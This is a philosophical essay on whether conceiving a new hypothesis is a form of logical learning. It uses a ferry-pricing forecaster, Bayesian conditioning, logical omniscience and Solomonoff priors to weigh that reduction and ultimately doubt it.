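# Unawareness as Incomplete Logical Knowledge: Is Conceiving a New Hypothesis a Logical Discovery?

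## Uncertainty, imperfect logic and missing hypotheses

Unawareness, in decision theory and epistemology, is the state of not having a proposition in mind. It differs from doubt, because someone who thinks rain unlikely still has an opinion about rain. A physicist in 1850 had no opinion about general relativity, since nobody had thought of it yet. Philosophers call the step from not entertaining a proposition to entertaining it awareness growth, and it is common outside science too. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn’t thought of that*, reports living in the United Kingdom for almost a decade before realising that parents there may give a child any middle name they like. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, observe that economists and computer scientists have long been interested in limits of awareness, while philosophers have taken an interest only recently.

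One proposal is that awareness growth is a kind of logical discovery, like finding the result of a long calculation. The example of a forecaster with several different gaps in her knowledge can show what this proposal would have to unify.

Ruth runs a ferry line and wants to forecast whether the rival line across the harbour will cut its fares this summer. She can think of two kinds of company it might be. A Matcher charges whatever Ruth charged the summer before, and she held her fares last year, so a Matcher will hold too. A Calculator puts fuel costs, bookings and wages into a pricing formula and charges the result. Ruth does not know which of the two she faces. She also does not know what a Calculator would charge, because although she has the formula and all the figures, working it through would take her a week. And she has never thought of a third kind of company, a Wrecker, whose owner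 wants Ruth out of business and will cut fares at any loss.

She does not know whether the rival is a Matcher or a Calculator. This is ordinary empirical uncertainty, which only evidence from the world can settle. She is also uncertain what the formula yields, but that uncertainty is logical, and thought or computation could settle it without new evidence. She is not uncertain about the Wrecker but unaware of it.

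### Priors and conditioning

Bayesians represent the strength of a belief as a probability, a number between 0 and 1. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before considering its evidence. The possibilities on Ruth's list exclude one another and, as far as she can see, leave nothing out, so their probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose she gives the Matcher 0.6 and the Calculator 0.4.

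In March the rival hires extra deckhands. Ruth thinks a Matcher would do this with probability 0.2 and a Calculator with probability 0.6. Multiplying by her prior probabilities for the two types gives four combinations: a Matcher that hires (0.12), a Matcher that does not (0.48), a Calculator that hires (0.24) and a Calculator that does not (0.16). She takes in the evidence by conditioning, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks into simple steps. First she sets every combination that conflicts with the evidence to zero, which removes the two without hiring. Then she scales up the other two by a common factor until they sum to 1. The 0.12 becomes one third and the 0.24 becomes two thirds, so she now thinks the rival is more likely to be a Calculator.

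After learning E, the new probability of a hypothesis H is P(H and E) divided by P(E). Conditioning preserves the ratios among the probabilities of the surviving combinations, so the hiring Calculator is still twice as probable as the hiring Matcher. The rule doesn't determine what Ruth's prior probabilities should have been. Some Bayesians allow any prior that obeys the rules of probability, and others add constraints, such as assigning equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour one possibility.

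### Why probability theory demands perfect logic

Conditioning copes well with Ruth's uncertainty about the type of her rival. It copes badly with the formula she has not run.

The trouble is that the axioms require P(B) to be at least P(A) whenever A implies B, because B is then true in every case in which A is true. Suppose the formula would return a fare cut if Ruth ran it. Then "the rival is a Calculator", together with the figures she already knows, implies "the rival will cut", so her probability for a cut must be at least two thirds. But Ruth doesn't know what the formula will return, so she splits the Calculator's share evenly and puts a cut at one third. Her probabilities therefore violate the axioms, even though each of her guesses was sensible.

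Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) illustrate the problem in *Logical Induction* with the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi. If that digit is a 7, this is a truth of arithmetic and follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, a perfect Bayesian must give a 7 probability zero. In neither case can it answer about one in ten, as someone who has not looked naturally would. Computers passed that digit long ago, but a perfect Bayesian must be just as certain about the digits beyond the 314 trillion that StorageReview and Micron took nearly 110 days to compute, according to Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026).

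This requirement, called logical omniscience, is to believe every logical truth and everything that follows from what one believes. For probabilities, it means assigning probability 1 to every theorem and never being more confident of a claim than of its consequences. Leonard Savage, a founder of Bayesian decision theory, noticed the odd result that a person betting on a remote digit of pi would have to compute it to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking took up the puzzle and remarked that it is entirely general and not specific to pi.

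*Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew 2020) sets out reasons why Bayesians have accepted the requirement. One is that they first used the theory for cases such as estimating the bias of a coin, where anyone who understands the set-up can immediately see the logical relations. Another is the Dutch book argument, which holds that probabilities are irrational if they commit a person to bets that together lose money whatever happens. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that a digit is not a 7 should be willing to pay $85 for a ticket that pays $100 if it is not a 7. If the digit is in fact a 7, buying the ticket loses money in every logically possible world.

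But a student halfway through a truth table is surely not irrational for being less than certain of the formula she is checking, even if it is a tautology. Pettigrew, building on Hacking, reads "whatever happens" as covering only the worlds that the bettor has not yet ruled out, so a sure loss shows irrationality only if it occurs in all of those worlds. Someone who has not done a calculation has not ruled out the worlds in which it gives a different result. Logical learning, on this account, is the ruling out of such worlds. Garrabrant and colleagues instead developed logical induction, which treats probabilities of mathematical sentences as market prices. On either approach, Ruth may keep her one third until she runs the formula.

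### The hypothesis that is not on the list

None of this helps Ruth with the Wrecker. Suppose that in April the rival gives up a profitable freight contract to put more boats on her route. Neither kind of company she knows of would be likely to do that. The chance is, say, one in a thousand for a Matcher and two in a thousand for a Calculator. Conditioning uses only the ratio of these chances, so her probability for the Calculator rises from two thirds to 0.8, even though a Calculator would almost never do this. She becomes more confident in a wrong hypothesis because the right one is not among those she considers.

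Then a deckhand mentions that the rival's owner has a grudge against her, and Ruth finally thinks of the Wrecker. Her probabilities for the Matcher and the Calculator already sum to 1, and the Wrecker is incompatible with both, so if she keeps those probabilities, the Wrecker must get zero. Conditioning cannot raise a probability of zero, so Ruth could watch the rival lose money for ten years and her probability for the Wrecker would not change. Romanovskiy gives a short proof. "Wrecker and E" implies "Wrecker", so its probability cannot exceed the Wrecker's, which is zero, and zero divided by P(E) is zero whatever E is. The same inequality caused the problem with the digit of pi.

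Before the deckhand spoke, Ruth's prior had no entry for the Wrecker, so strictly speaking she hadn't even given it probability zero. Conditioning can't add an entry, because it only redistributes probability among those that already exist.

A Bayesian might answer that a proper prior would have covered the Wrecker from the start. Romanovskiy distinguishes two versions of the problem. In the first, the agent has probabilities for every possible proposition, including theories not yet conceived, so the agent's awareness cannot grow. The philosopher Clark Glymour described this view in 1980 by saying that "an ideal Bayesian would never suffer the embarrassment of a novel theory", and he offered it as a reason against being a Bayesian, since scientists regularly encounter novel theories. In the second, the agent has probabilities only for a modest list of propositions, so new ones can turn up,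 but the agent has no probabilities for them in advance. Romanovskiy prefers the second version. He argues that probabilities for everything would amount to a kind of foreknowledge, because today's scientists cannot know the content of future theories, and that no norm that presupposed such foreknowledge could guide anybody. Savage also meant his theory for "small worlds", decision problems that a person has deliberately kept narrow.

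### Refinement, expansion and the catch-all

Awareness can grow without running into the problem of zero probability. Suppose Ruth realises that a Matcher might copy only her standard fare or might copy her child fares as well. This is refinement, because she has split a possibility she already had and can divide the Matcher's probability between the two cases. Adding the Wrecker is expansion, because it lies outside everything she had considered.

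Expansion and refinement can also happen together. Steele and Stefánsson describe a tenant deciding whether to keep renting or to buy, who has considered only whether the landlord will raise the rent. The thought that the landlord might sell the flat expands the tenant's possibilities, while the thought that interest rates might go up, which matters to a buyer, refines them. The tenant could have both thoughts at once.

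Conditioning has trouble with expansion, but an old device turns expansion into refinement. The agent adds a catch-all to its list, the hypothesis that none of the others listed is true. Ruth might have begun with 0.54 for the Matcher, 0.36 for the Calculator and 0.10 for "neither". On thinking of the Wrecker, she would take its probability from the 0.10, perhaps giving it 0.04 and leaving 0.06 for anything she still hasn't thought of. De Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* credits the term to Abner Shimony (1970) and explains that orthodox Bayesians need the device because they take the total probability of 1 to cover everything that is logically or metaphysically possible, which does not change when somebody has an idea. A person who wonders whether a wrapped book is a novel or a volume of poems, and has never heard of short stories, must therefore already have given some probability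 to the possibilities that include short stories.

Many philosophers distrust the catch-all because it is hard to see what would justify giving it a probability of 0.10 rather than 0.3. To condition on the new deckhands, Ruth would also need to know how probable that hiring was if the rival was neither a Matcher nor a Calculator, and she has no picture of such a company. De Canson thinks the worry is overstated. If the giver of the book is known to love experimental writing, "neither a novel nor poems" may be the easiest option to assess. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent can even make sense of "all the other ways the world might be". And even if the 0.10 were justified, it would only reserve room for the Wrecker. Ruth could not work out from the catch-all alone how much of the 0.10 the Wrecker should get.

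### Is a missing hypothesis a missing inference?

Writers on imperfect logic and missing hypotheses have mostly kept the two apart by assumption. Romanovskiy assumes that his agents have unlimited logical powers, but they still fail to think of the Mexican restaurant around the corner. Garrabrant and colleagues study reasoners that assign a probability to every statement in a given formal language, so these reasoners leave out no statement in that language, however little they know about it.

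Perhaps Ruth's failure to think of the Wrecker is a special case of her failure to work out what she was already committed to. Suppose her prior was always something like a rule that gives every describable way of running a ferry company a probability according to how simple its description is, rather than a list with two entries. Such a rule would already imply a probability for the Wrecker. On thinking of the Wrecker, Ruth would be finding out that number, much as she would find out the Calculator's fare if she spent a week working through the formula. The reduction is the thesis that awareness growth in general is logical learning about a prior that was already defined. On the rival view, the Wrecker had no probability until Ruth conceived of it, and she then has to settle on one by whatever standards she can find.

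Work on agents that commit themselves early made the question pressing. An updateless agent follows the policy its prior rates best and does not re-plan from its updated beliefs. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin asked what should happen when such an agent thinks of a possibility that its prior left out. They worried that advanced AI systems might bind themselves to a bargaining strategy before considering everything relevant to it. They modelled unawareness directly, in a game of Chicken, and had the agent revise its prior when its awareness grew. The agent does this by specifying a new prior over everything it can now conceive of, not by conditioning the old one. They left open how it should choose the new prior, treating the method as an input to their model. They also set aside logical uncertainty and left the handling of "logical unawareness" to future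 work.

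## Telling a new idea from a new inference

Thinking of the Wrecker seems to be a different achievement from running the pricing formula, and Ruth could apparently do either without the other. A defender of the reduction has to explain why this appearance is misleading or show that it doesn't undermine the reduction.

In *Awareness of and awareness that*, Fernández-Fernández and Velázquez-Quesada distinguish being aware *of* a claim, which means entertaining it, from being aware *that* it holds, which means accepting it as true. Someone trying to prove a theorem may have accepted all the premises and have the conclusion written in front of her, yet not accept the conclusion because she hasn't made the inference. In their model, an agent has a set of basic claims and is aware of every sentence built only from those claims. When she draws every inference open to her, she accepts more, but the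 set doesn't change. Claims that follow from what she accepts but that she isn't entertaining are called currently "unreachable" knowledge. To reach one, she must both come to entertain it and deduce it.

This separation is stipulated, so it can't refute the reduction. It does show that the distinction is coherent, but not how well the distinction sorts actual cases.

### Simulations, cars, coups and Newton

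Tom has never wondered whether he might be living inside a computer simulation. One evening a friend raises the possibility, and he sees what she means. This is about as pure a case of awareness growth as one could find. It is hard to see what could make it true that Tom had already given the idea a probability of, say, one in a thousand rather than one in fifty, since nothing he had said or done depended on which it was.

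A year later Tom reads the philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument. Very roughly, if civilisations run huge numbers of simulations of people like their ancestors, then most people with experiences like ours are simulated. Suppose Tom already thought there was a 30 per cent chance that such simulations are common. He also thought that, if they are, 99 in every 100 people with lives like his are simulated, and that he had no way of telling which group he was in. But he had never put these opinions together, and he gave "I am in a simulation" a probability of about 1 per cent. Multiplying 0.3 by 0.99 gives him nearly 30 per cent. This is logical learning, because he has found that his 1 per cent did not fit his other opinions and has not discovered a new way for the world to be.

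Tom's case is a clear example of a new inference without a new idea only because he already held all the premises. If Bostrom's argument first made him wonder how many simulations there might be, it gave him new ideas along with the inference, as philosophical arguments often do.

Another of Tom's friends has thought of simulations, but only as a kind of video game, and gives them 1 per cent. Then she realises that historians might run one to study the past. A research simulation is still a simulation, so she has refined a possibility she already had. But she also raises the total to 3 per cent, with 2 of the 3 points on historians. Refinement can't explain the rise, because splitting a possibility leaves its total unchanged. Her having overlooked a motive she should have counted makes the rise logical learning only if her earlier opinions already implied 3 per cent. If the old 1 per cent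 was only her guess about how likely people are to build such games, it implied nothing about historians. So it is unclear whether the rise is logical learning, which is the point in dispute in the reduction.

Suppose someone who has never pictured a rainbow-coloured car, or put those words together, sees one for the first time. Whether her awareness grows depends on what it means to have a possibility in mind. If it means having actually had the thought, her awareness grows. (She also learns that the possibility is actual, which is ordinary evidence.) But she already knew what cars and rainbows were, and would have said yes at once if asked whether a car could have those colours. So her awareness doesn't grow if having a possibility in mind only means being able to form the thought from ideas she already had.

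A modeller can enter "there is a rainbow-coloured car" as a basic claim or build it from smaller parts, so the logicians' stock of basic claims doesn't settle whether a hypothesis is a new idea or a new inference. Ruth's case is similarly unclear, because she already knew what owners, grudges and losses were and didn't need to learn a new word to think of the Wrecker.

A forecaster who relies on past frequencies can allow for a possibility she has never thought of. Suppose she wants to estimate the chance that a certain government will fall next year. She finds 200 comparable cases, in 10 of which the government fell, and answers 5 per cent. She has not considered that a natural disaster might bring a government down, although two of the ten fell in the chaos after an earthquake or a flood. When she learns that a flood has brought down this government too, her awareness grows, because she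 had never considered this cause. But the two earlier cases had already contributed one of her five percentage points. If she had thought of disasters earlier and added a point for them, she would have counted them twice.

Her oversight didn't matter to anyone who needed only the overall chance, but an aid agency deciding where to store tents would have wanted to know how that chance was split.

This case supports the reduction better than any so far. If the forecaster's file listed the cause of each collapse, she could have found the one point for disasters by counting, which is further computation. But forecasters seldom stop at the raw frequency. Suppose she had cut her 5 per cent to 3 because this country's army is unusually loyal. She never asked herself whether she was also cutting the share for disasters, and there may be no answer. In practice, it will often be vague how far a forecast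 accounts for something the forecaster never thought of.

Learning Newtonian physics involves new ideas, logical updates and empirical updates. Most people would never have thought of the law that force equals mass times acceleration, so for them the law is a new idea. But some will have already imagined an object that gets a push in empty space and never slows down, and thought it unlikely. When they learn the law, they come to think it more likely. Part of that change is logical, because the law implies that an object with mass and no force on it has zero acceleration, so its speed stays the same. The rest is empirical, because thought alone can't establish that the law is true of our world. So an update that involves no new idea isn't necessarily a logical one.

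### The mathematician who learns nothing else

A mathematical example removes the empirical part. *Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020) describes a mathematician who becomes aware of the Riemann hypothesis and learns nothing else. The hypothesis, conjectured in 1859, concerns where a certain function takes the value zero. Levent Alpöge released a proof of it in November 2026, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The mathematician in the example has no proof, but he may still change his methods and his beliefs about what is true. For instance, he might start asking what would follow if the hypothesis held.

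Halpern and Piermont use two updates to model someone learning a truth he had never thought of. He first becomes aware of the claim and then learns that it is true, which they handle by conditioning. But conditioning on a mathematical claim such as the Riemann hypothesis changes nothing unless the mathematician gave some probability to states in which it is false. If the hypothesis follows from the accepted axioms of mathematics, those states are impossible. The second update therefore needs some account of logical uncertainty to model learning a mathematical truth.

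An open problem shows the first step, conceiving a hypothesis, by itself. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow imagines an engineer whose boss wants 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. No known method does much better than going through every group of that size. The engineer could hunt for a shortcut for months before it occurred to her that there might not be one. She would then have a new hypothesis that neither she nor anyone else could settle by inference, because P versus NP was still open as of 3 December 2026.

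So a person can have the idea without making the inference, as the engineer does, or make an inference without a new idea, as Tom did when he multiplied.

The reduction is also peculiar because Ruth's case differs from the mathematical ones. The axioms the mathematician accepted already implied the Riemann hypothesis before he had heard of it, but nothing Ruth accepted implied that her rival was a Wrecker. Defenders of the reduction hold only that her prior implied a *probability* for the Wrecker, so she could have worked out a fact about her prior but not about the ferry company.

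### Removing worlds and adding them

Pettigrew, following Hacking, calls the worlds that a person has not yet ruled out personally possible, though some of them are logically impossible. He treats empirical and logical learning alike, as ruling out some of these worlds. Seeing a goat rules out the worlds with no goat there, and finishing a truth table for a tautology rules out the worlds in which it is false.

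We can describe Ruth's position in March, after the rival hired its deckhands, with four worlds. The rival is either a Matcher or a Calculator, and the formula returns either a cut or a hold. Ruth assigns probability one third to the Matcher and two thirds to the Calculator, and she has no idea what the formula returns. The table also shows what happens if she runs the formula and it returns a cut, and what might happen if she instead thinks of the Wrecker without running it.

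| Rival | Formula returns | In March | After running the formula | After thinking of the Wrecker instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matcher | cut | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0.15 |
| Matcher | hold | 1/6 | removed | 0.15 |
| Calculator | cut | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.30 |
| Calculator | hold | 1/3 | removed | 0.30 |
| Wrecker | cut | no such world | no such world | 0.05 |
| Wrecker | hold | no such world | no such world | 0.05 |

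Running the formula takes her from four worlds to two. The two that go were impossible all along, since the formula could not have returned a hold on those figures. She doubles the other two, and her probability that the rival will cut rises from one third to two thirds. Her opinion about who the rival is stays put, as it should, because doing sums is no evidence about that. (This is why the worlds must record the formula's result even for a Matcher. With just three equally likely worlds, "Matcher", "Calculator that cuts" and "Calculator that holds", striking out the last would drop the Calculator from two thirds to a half.)

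When she thinks of the Wrecker, she goes from four worlds to six. She chooses to give it a probability of 0.10 and to reduce each old world's probability by a tenth, and her four March numbers don't determine either choice. Refinement also adds worlds. If she wonders whether a Matcher would copy her child fares, each Matcher world splits in two, which again makes six, but the Matcher's total probability doesn't change.

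Pettigrew uses a theorem of the statistician I. J. Good to argue that a person should do more logical work when the expected gain to her later decisions exceeds the cost. Suppose that preparing for a fare war would cost Ruth $4,000, and that a cut would cost her $9,000 if she were unprepared. If the probability of a cut is one third, staying unprepared has an expected cost of $3,000, so she would not prepare. If she runs the formula first, there is an even chance that it returns a hold, and then neither kind of rival will cut and she loses nothing. Otherwise the probability of a cut rises to two thirds, and she prepares for $4,000. Her expected cost is then $2,000, so the answer is worth up to $1,000 of her time. She could calculate this only because she knew what answers the formula might give, so she could not have calculated in the same way what thinking of the Wrecker would be worth.

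The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects to the impossible worlds. He considers a chess player who fails to see that a move allows an easy checkmate, and asks what sort of situation the player was supposedly taking seriously, and whether it was one in which the opponent's bishop cannot move. He finds no plausible answer and thinks the trouble is "one of access, not ignorance". Pettigrew can reply that a world only has to settle the truth or falsity of every sentence the agent has an opinion about, which a row in a table does without any story to go with it. That reply defends the formal method, though perhaps not as an account of how the player thinks. But Schwarz's diagnosis would fit the reduction fairly well, since a prior containing a number that its owner can't get at also presents a problem of access.

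### Can adding be a kind of removing?

A new sentence can add worlds even when all its parts are familiar. Suppose Ruth gives a probability of 0.3 to the harbour closing on Saturday and 0.4 to its closing on Sunday. Two sentences, each true or false, make four worlds. Then she reads on an insurance form: "It is not the case that the harbour will stay open on both days." Until she works out what this means, it might be true or false in each of the four worlds, so she now has eight. Once she sees that it means only that the harbour will close on at least one of the days, she can rule out half of the eight and is back to four. Pettigrew works through this removal using letters for sentences and derives the limits on her probability for the new sentence. It must be at least 0.4, the larger of the two old probabilities, and at most 0.7, their sum. If she also gives a probability of, say, 0.1 to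 the harbour closing on both days, her probability for the new sentence must be 0.6.

The reduction is correct in Ruth's case. She encountered a new sentence and inferred what her old opinions already implied about it. The rainbow-coloured car may be another such case.

Ruth cannot arrive at the Wrecker hypothesis by splitting her old worlds. If she splits each of her four worlds in March by whether the rival is a Wrecker, she again gets eight, and in all eight the rival is a Matcher or a Calculator. A Wrecker is neither, so inference rules out every world with a Wrecker in it. She needs new worlds in which the rival is neither a Matcher nor a Calculator.

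Ruth's set of possible worlds may have included worlds with a Wrecker before the deckhand's remark. Hacking defines a world as personally possible for someone who has not ruled it out, and Ruth had never ruled out a world with a Wrecker because she had never considered one. Taken literally, this definition implies that the remark added nothing to her set. Pettigrew's tables suggest a narrower reading, in which the worlds are just the rows for the sentences the agent has in mind, and Pettigrew says that bringing in another sentence would expand the set.

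Even the generous reading doesn't get Ruth to 0.10. Pettigrew's rule of superconditioning covers learning that rules out worlds without teaching the agent any sentence she had an opinion about. The agent finds weights for the worlds that reproduce her current probabilities, removes the worlds she has excluded and scales up the rest. Ruth's probabilities for the Matcher and the Calculator sum to 1, so any weights that reproduce them give the Wrecker worlds zero, and scaling up leaves them at zero. For the child fares, however, her opinions don't determine the weights, because any division of the Matcher's third between "copies them" and "doesn't" reproduces her opinions equally well.

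To turn the arrival of the Wrecker into a removal, then, one has to credit Ruth beforehand with the larger set of worlds and also with weights that go beyond her stated opinions. The rule that rates every describable kind of company would supply both. Suppose the rule gives the Wrecker either 0.10 or 0.02, that Ruth has not worked out which, and that she thinks the two equally likely. There are four worlds again:

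- the rule returns 0.10 and the rival is a Wrecker: 0.05
- the rule returns 0.10 and the rival is not a Wrecker: 0.45
- the rule returns 0.02 and the rival is a Wrecker: 0.01
- the rule returns 0.02 and the rival is not a Wrecker: 0.49

Ruth runs the rule and gets 0.10. This result eliminates the last two worlds and doubles the probabilities of the first two, so her probability that the rival is a Wrecker becomes 0.10. This is the same kind of logical learning she did with the pricing formula, and it gives the number she previously had to choose. But each of the four worlds specifies whether the rival is a Wrecker, and Ruth could not have told the first from the second until the deckhand spoke.

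The cases establish that having an idea and drawing an inference are different events as we ordinarily describe them, but different events don't always need different models. One calculator does both addition and long division, for example. A single model could cover Ruth's two discoveries if there were good reason to say that she had the rule, and the worlds it ranges over, before she thought of a Wrecker.

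## The argument that a new hypothesis is a discovery about an existing prior

The case for crediting Ruth with such a rule rests on four premises:

1. Before a new hypothesis occurs to an agent, her state of mind already fixes a rule that gives a probability to every hypothesis expressible in some language.
2. The new hypothesis is expressible in that language.
3. She has not yet computed the probability that the rule gives it.
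4. Conceiving the hypothesis consists in starting that computation.

If all four are true, conceiving the hypothesis is logical learning, because it is the first step in working out, by thought alone, a number that the rule had already fixed.

Ray Solomonoff's prior over computer programs, devised in the 1960s, shows how this could work. Each hypothesis is a program that prints predictions, and its weight is the chance of producing the program by tossing a coin for every bit. No program may be the beginning of a longer one, or the weights could add up to more than 1. A 40-bit program therefore has a weight of 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in 1.1 trillion, even if nobody has looked at it. Suppose one such program describes a Wrecker. When Ruth comes across it, she can find its weight by counting the bits. If she later notices that a 30-bit program makes the same predictions, she must add that program's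 weight, which is about a thousand times larger. In both cases she would be making a logical discovery about a prior that had not changed.

Supporters of Solomonoff's prior count this as a merit. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter 2007) lists among the prior's advantages that it "avoids the old-evidence and updating problem", the difficulty of saying how existing evidence bears on a theory thought of later. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a "new" hypothesis the weight of its shortest program, as if it had been in the class of hypotheses all along. But an agent can have been relying on such a prior only if she already had one.

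### Whether Ruth has a rule for everything

A machine with a simplified prior of this kind built in would satisfy the first premise. The prior would have to be simplified because Solomonoff's own is not computable, so no scientist or AI system could use it, as *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out. It is much less obvious that Ruth satisfies the first premise.

Surprise is some evidence that people have attitudes to possibilities they have never thought of. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, imagines a guest in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord. The guest hears singing from the shower and wonders which of the two it is, and nobody else occurs to him. Then he runs the kitchen tap, which disrupts the shower, and the singer shouts a complaint to the landlord that reveals he is another tenant. If this is the guest's first visit and the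 place looks like communal accommodation, he will hardly be surprised. If he is a close friend who has often stayed in this cosy flat and usually hears all his hosts' news, he will be astonished. Mahtani argues that unless the guest already had some attitude to the possibility of another tenant, this difference in surprise would have no psychological explanation.

This is a good argument that the friend had some attitude beforehand, but a weaker argument that the attitude was a probability. He believes that his hosts tell him everything, and that belief would make him astonished by a secret tenant, or a secret dog, even if he had never assigned a probability to either. Mahtani leaves open whether he had a probability all along, in which case he was never really unaware, or an attitude of some other kind.

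A common proposal is that a person's probability for a claim is whatever her betting behaviour would reveal, but Mahtani asks under what circumstances it would have to be revealed. To find out what Ruth would pay for a ticket that wins $100 if her rival is a Wrecker, somebody has to offer her the ticket, and the offer makes her think of the Wrecker. The test therefore measures her opinion after she has had the idea. Before then, she may be disposed to form a probability of 0.10 without having one, just as a man who would be frightened if you told him there was a wasp on his collar is not frightened yet.

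Her price may also depend on who makes the offer. She might pay $10 if a deckhand suggests the bet at the end of a bad week, and $2 if her accountant mentions it over lunch. One rule that fits all her earlier opinions gives the Wrecker a probability of 0.10, another gives it 0.02, and her earlier thoughts and actions may not favour either rule. This is worse than having one rule and not knowing which number it returns, because she could then run the rule and find out. If both rules fit her equally well, there may be no fact about which is hers, and she could not settle the question by computing.

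Decreeing that her rule is the one based on program length wouldn't help either, because length depends on the programming language. Suppose that one language describes a Matcher in 35 bits and a Wrecker in 40, which makes the Matcher 32 times as probable. Another language, with a short word for "grudge", might still need 35 bits for the Matcher but only 34 for the Wrecker, which would make the Wrecker twice as probable. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* makes this point generally: different universal machines for running the programs yield different priors and different predictions. The predictions converge as data accumulate, but Ruth has only a few months of data. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, an essay on updateless agents, starts from our uncertainty about what "our prior" is but ends by preferring to speak of "the correct" prior.

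Ruth might instead have a method for dividing probability among the hypotheses on her list, without having a probability for everything that could go on it. Suppose she always divides it equally, so that two kinds of rival get a half each and three get a third each. Macé and colleagues give a similar example, in which a player who has just thought of a second type of opponent assigns each type a half. Ruth had her method before the new idea, and applying it to the longer list is arithmetic. But the Wrecker had no probability beforehand, because the figure of one third depends on the list having exactly three entries. Someone like Ruth does some logical learning when her awareness grows, but she learns about her method, not about a prior that already covered the Wrecker.

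I think this is the most plausible remnant of the first premise for human beings.

### Whether she could have expressed it

Some ideas seem to need new words. Nobody in 1800 had the concept of an electron, so it is hard to see how a rule in a chemist's head then could have given electrons a probability. Mahtani sets such cases aside and says the argument from dispositions may not hold for radically new concepts.

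A defender of the reduction can reply that a rich enough code does not need the word. Some program predicts what electrons do in a vacuum tube, and it was one of the possible strings of bits before anybody built the tube. Whatever people write down will be a finite string of symbols, and a prior can give some weight to every finite string, though not to every number between 0 and 1, because there are too many of them. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* gives the example of a statistician who spreads her probability evenly over all the possible proportions of black ravens. She gives "all ravens are black" a probability of zero, and seeing a million black ravens will not raise it. The prior over programs avoids this by giving some weight to every proportion that a program can compute, including exactly 1 and 1/π.

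But finite strings of English get their meanings from the people who use them. Someone could have written "electron" in 1800, but nobody had yet given the word its meaning in physics. Programs suit the defender better, because the machine that runs a program determines what the program predicts.

The drawback is that Ruth doesn't think in terms of programs. *Don't choose theories* (2017) argues that Solomonoff's programs do not correspond to theories, since the same theory run with different random seeds gives different programs. A Wrecker might cut fares in May or in June, by a tenth or by half, and each pattern would have its own programs. To get a probability for "the rival is a Wrecker", Ruth would have to pick out the programs that count as Wreckers and add up their weights. It is hard to see how she could pick them out without already having the idea of a Wrecker.

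If somebody had shown Ruth the 40 bits before the deckhand spoke, she would have seen only noughts and ones. Even someone who has an idea in two forms may not realise that they are the same idea. De Canson mentions a reader who wonders whether a book is by bell hooks or by Gloria Jean Watkins, not knowing that they are the same person. Ruth could likewise have the program on her desk while thinking about the Wrecker, and not connect the two.

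So a code can express a hypothesis that its owner does not have. The second premise still holds, at least for hypotheses with computable predictions, because it requires only that the language can express the hypothesis. The defender still has to show that if the language can express the hypothesis, Ruth has it.

### What she had computed already

Hardly anyone would dispute the third premise, that Ruth had not worked out a probability for the Wrecker. But it has the awkward consequence that the probabilities she had worked out were wrong. At the start she gave the Matcher 0.6 and the Calculator 0.4. If her rule really gave the Wrecker 0.10 and divided the rest in the same proportions, the Matcher's probability was only 0.54. She would have paid up to $60 for a ticket worth $100 if the rival was a Matcher, although by her own prior it was worth $54.

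The defender could say that Ruth was wrong about her own prior, just as she might be wrong about what a Calculator would charge. That is coherent, but Ruth based her bets and plans on 0.6 and had never used 0.54 for anything, so it would be odd to insist that 0.54 was what she really thought. Alternatively, the defender could say that her 0.6 was the Matcher's probability on the assumption that the rival was one of the two kinds she had considered. The arithmetic fits, since 0.54 divided by 0.90 is 0.6. But Ruth did not know that she was making an assumption, and she would have bought the ticket without requiring a refund if the rival turned out to be something else.

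### Reaching an idea and having a view about it

With the prior over programs, finding a given program's weight is easier than finding the program. A computer that wrote out every 40-bit string in numerical order, at a million a second, would need nearly thirteen days. Suppose it reaches the Wrecker on the ninth day. On the first day, its owner already knows that any 40-bit program on the list will have a weight of 2⁻⁴⁰, and her search is certain to reach the Wrecker, but she does not yet have a view about Wreckers.

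This is a serious problem for the fourth premise, which identifies conceiving a hypothesis with starting to compute its probability. The rule needs a hypothesis as input, so Ruth cannot start computing the Wrecker's probability until she has conceived of the Wrecker.

The search may well be a computation too, one that Ruth's brain carries out while she is thinking about something else. But it produces a hypothesis, and finding a hypothesis is different from finding its probability. Someone who knew exactly which search they were running would learn a logical truth when it finished, such as what the 700-billionth string is. That truth would be about the search rather than the prior, and people don't know which search their brains are running, if they are running one. Besides, Ruth thought of the Wrecker because of something a deckhand said, not by searching.

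The defender would do better to weaken the premise and say that conceiving a hypothesis makes the computation possible. The argument would then have the smaller conclusion that working out how probable a new idea is may be logical learning, though getting the idea is not. Even this conclusion needs the first premise, because Ruth has no answer to work out unless a rule already covers the new idea.

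### Modelling Ruth with a prior and saying that she had one

A theorist can model Ruth as having had a prior over everything, but that doesn't show that she had one. Suppose that after the deckhand's remark she settles on 0.10 for the Wrecker. The theorist writes down a prior of 0.54, 0.36 and 0.10, and explains her old figures of 0.6 and 0.4 as the probabilities of the first two hypotheses on the assumption that one of them is true. If she settles on 0.30 instead, he writes down 0.42, 0.28 and 0.30, which fits her old figures equally well because 0.42 is six tenths of 0.70. Some prior will fit whatever she does, so the fact that one fits is no evidence that she was consulting it.

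Romanovskiy notes a similar gap in a well-known argument for Bayesianism. The argument shows that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions can be *represented* as having probabilities, but its supporters usually need a further premise to conclude that the person actually has them.

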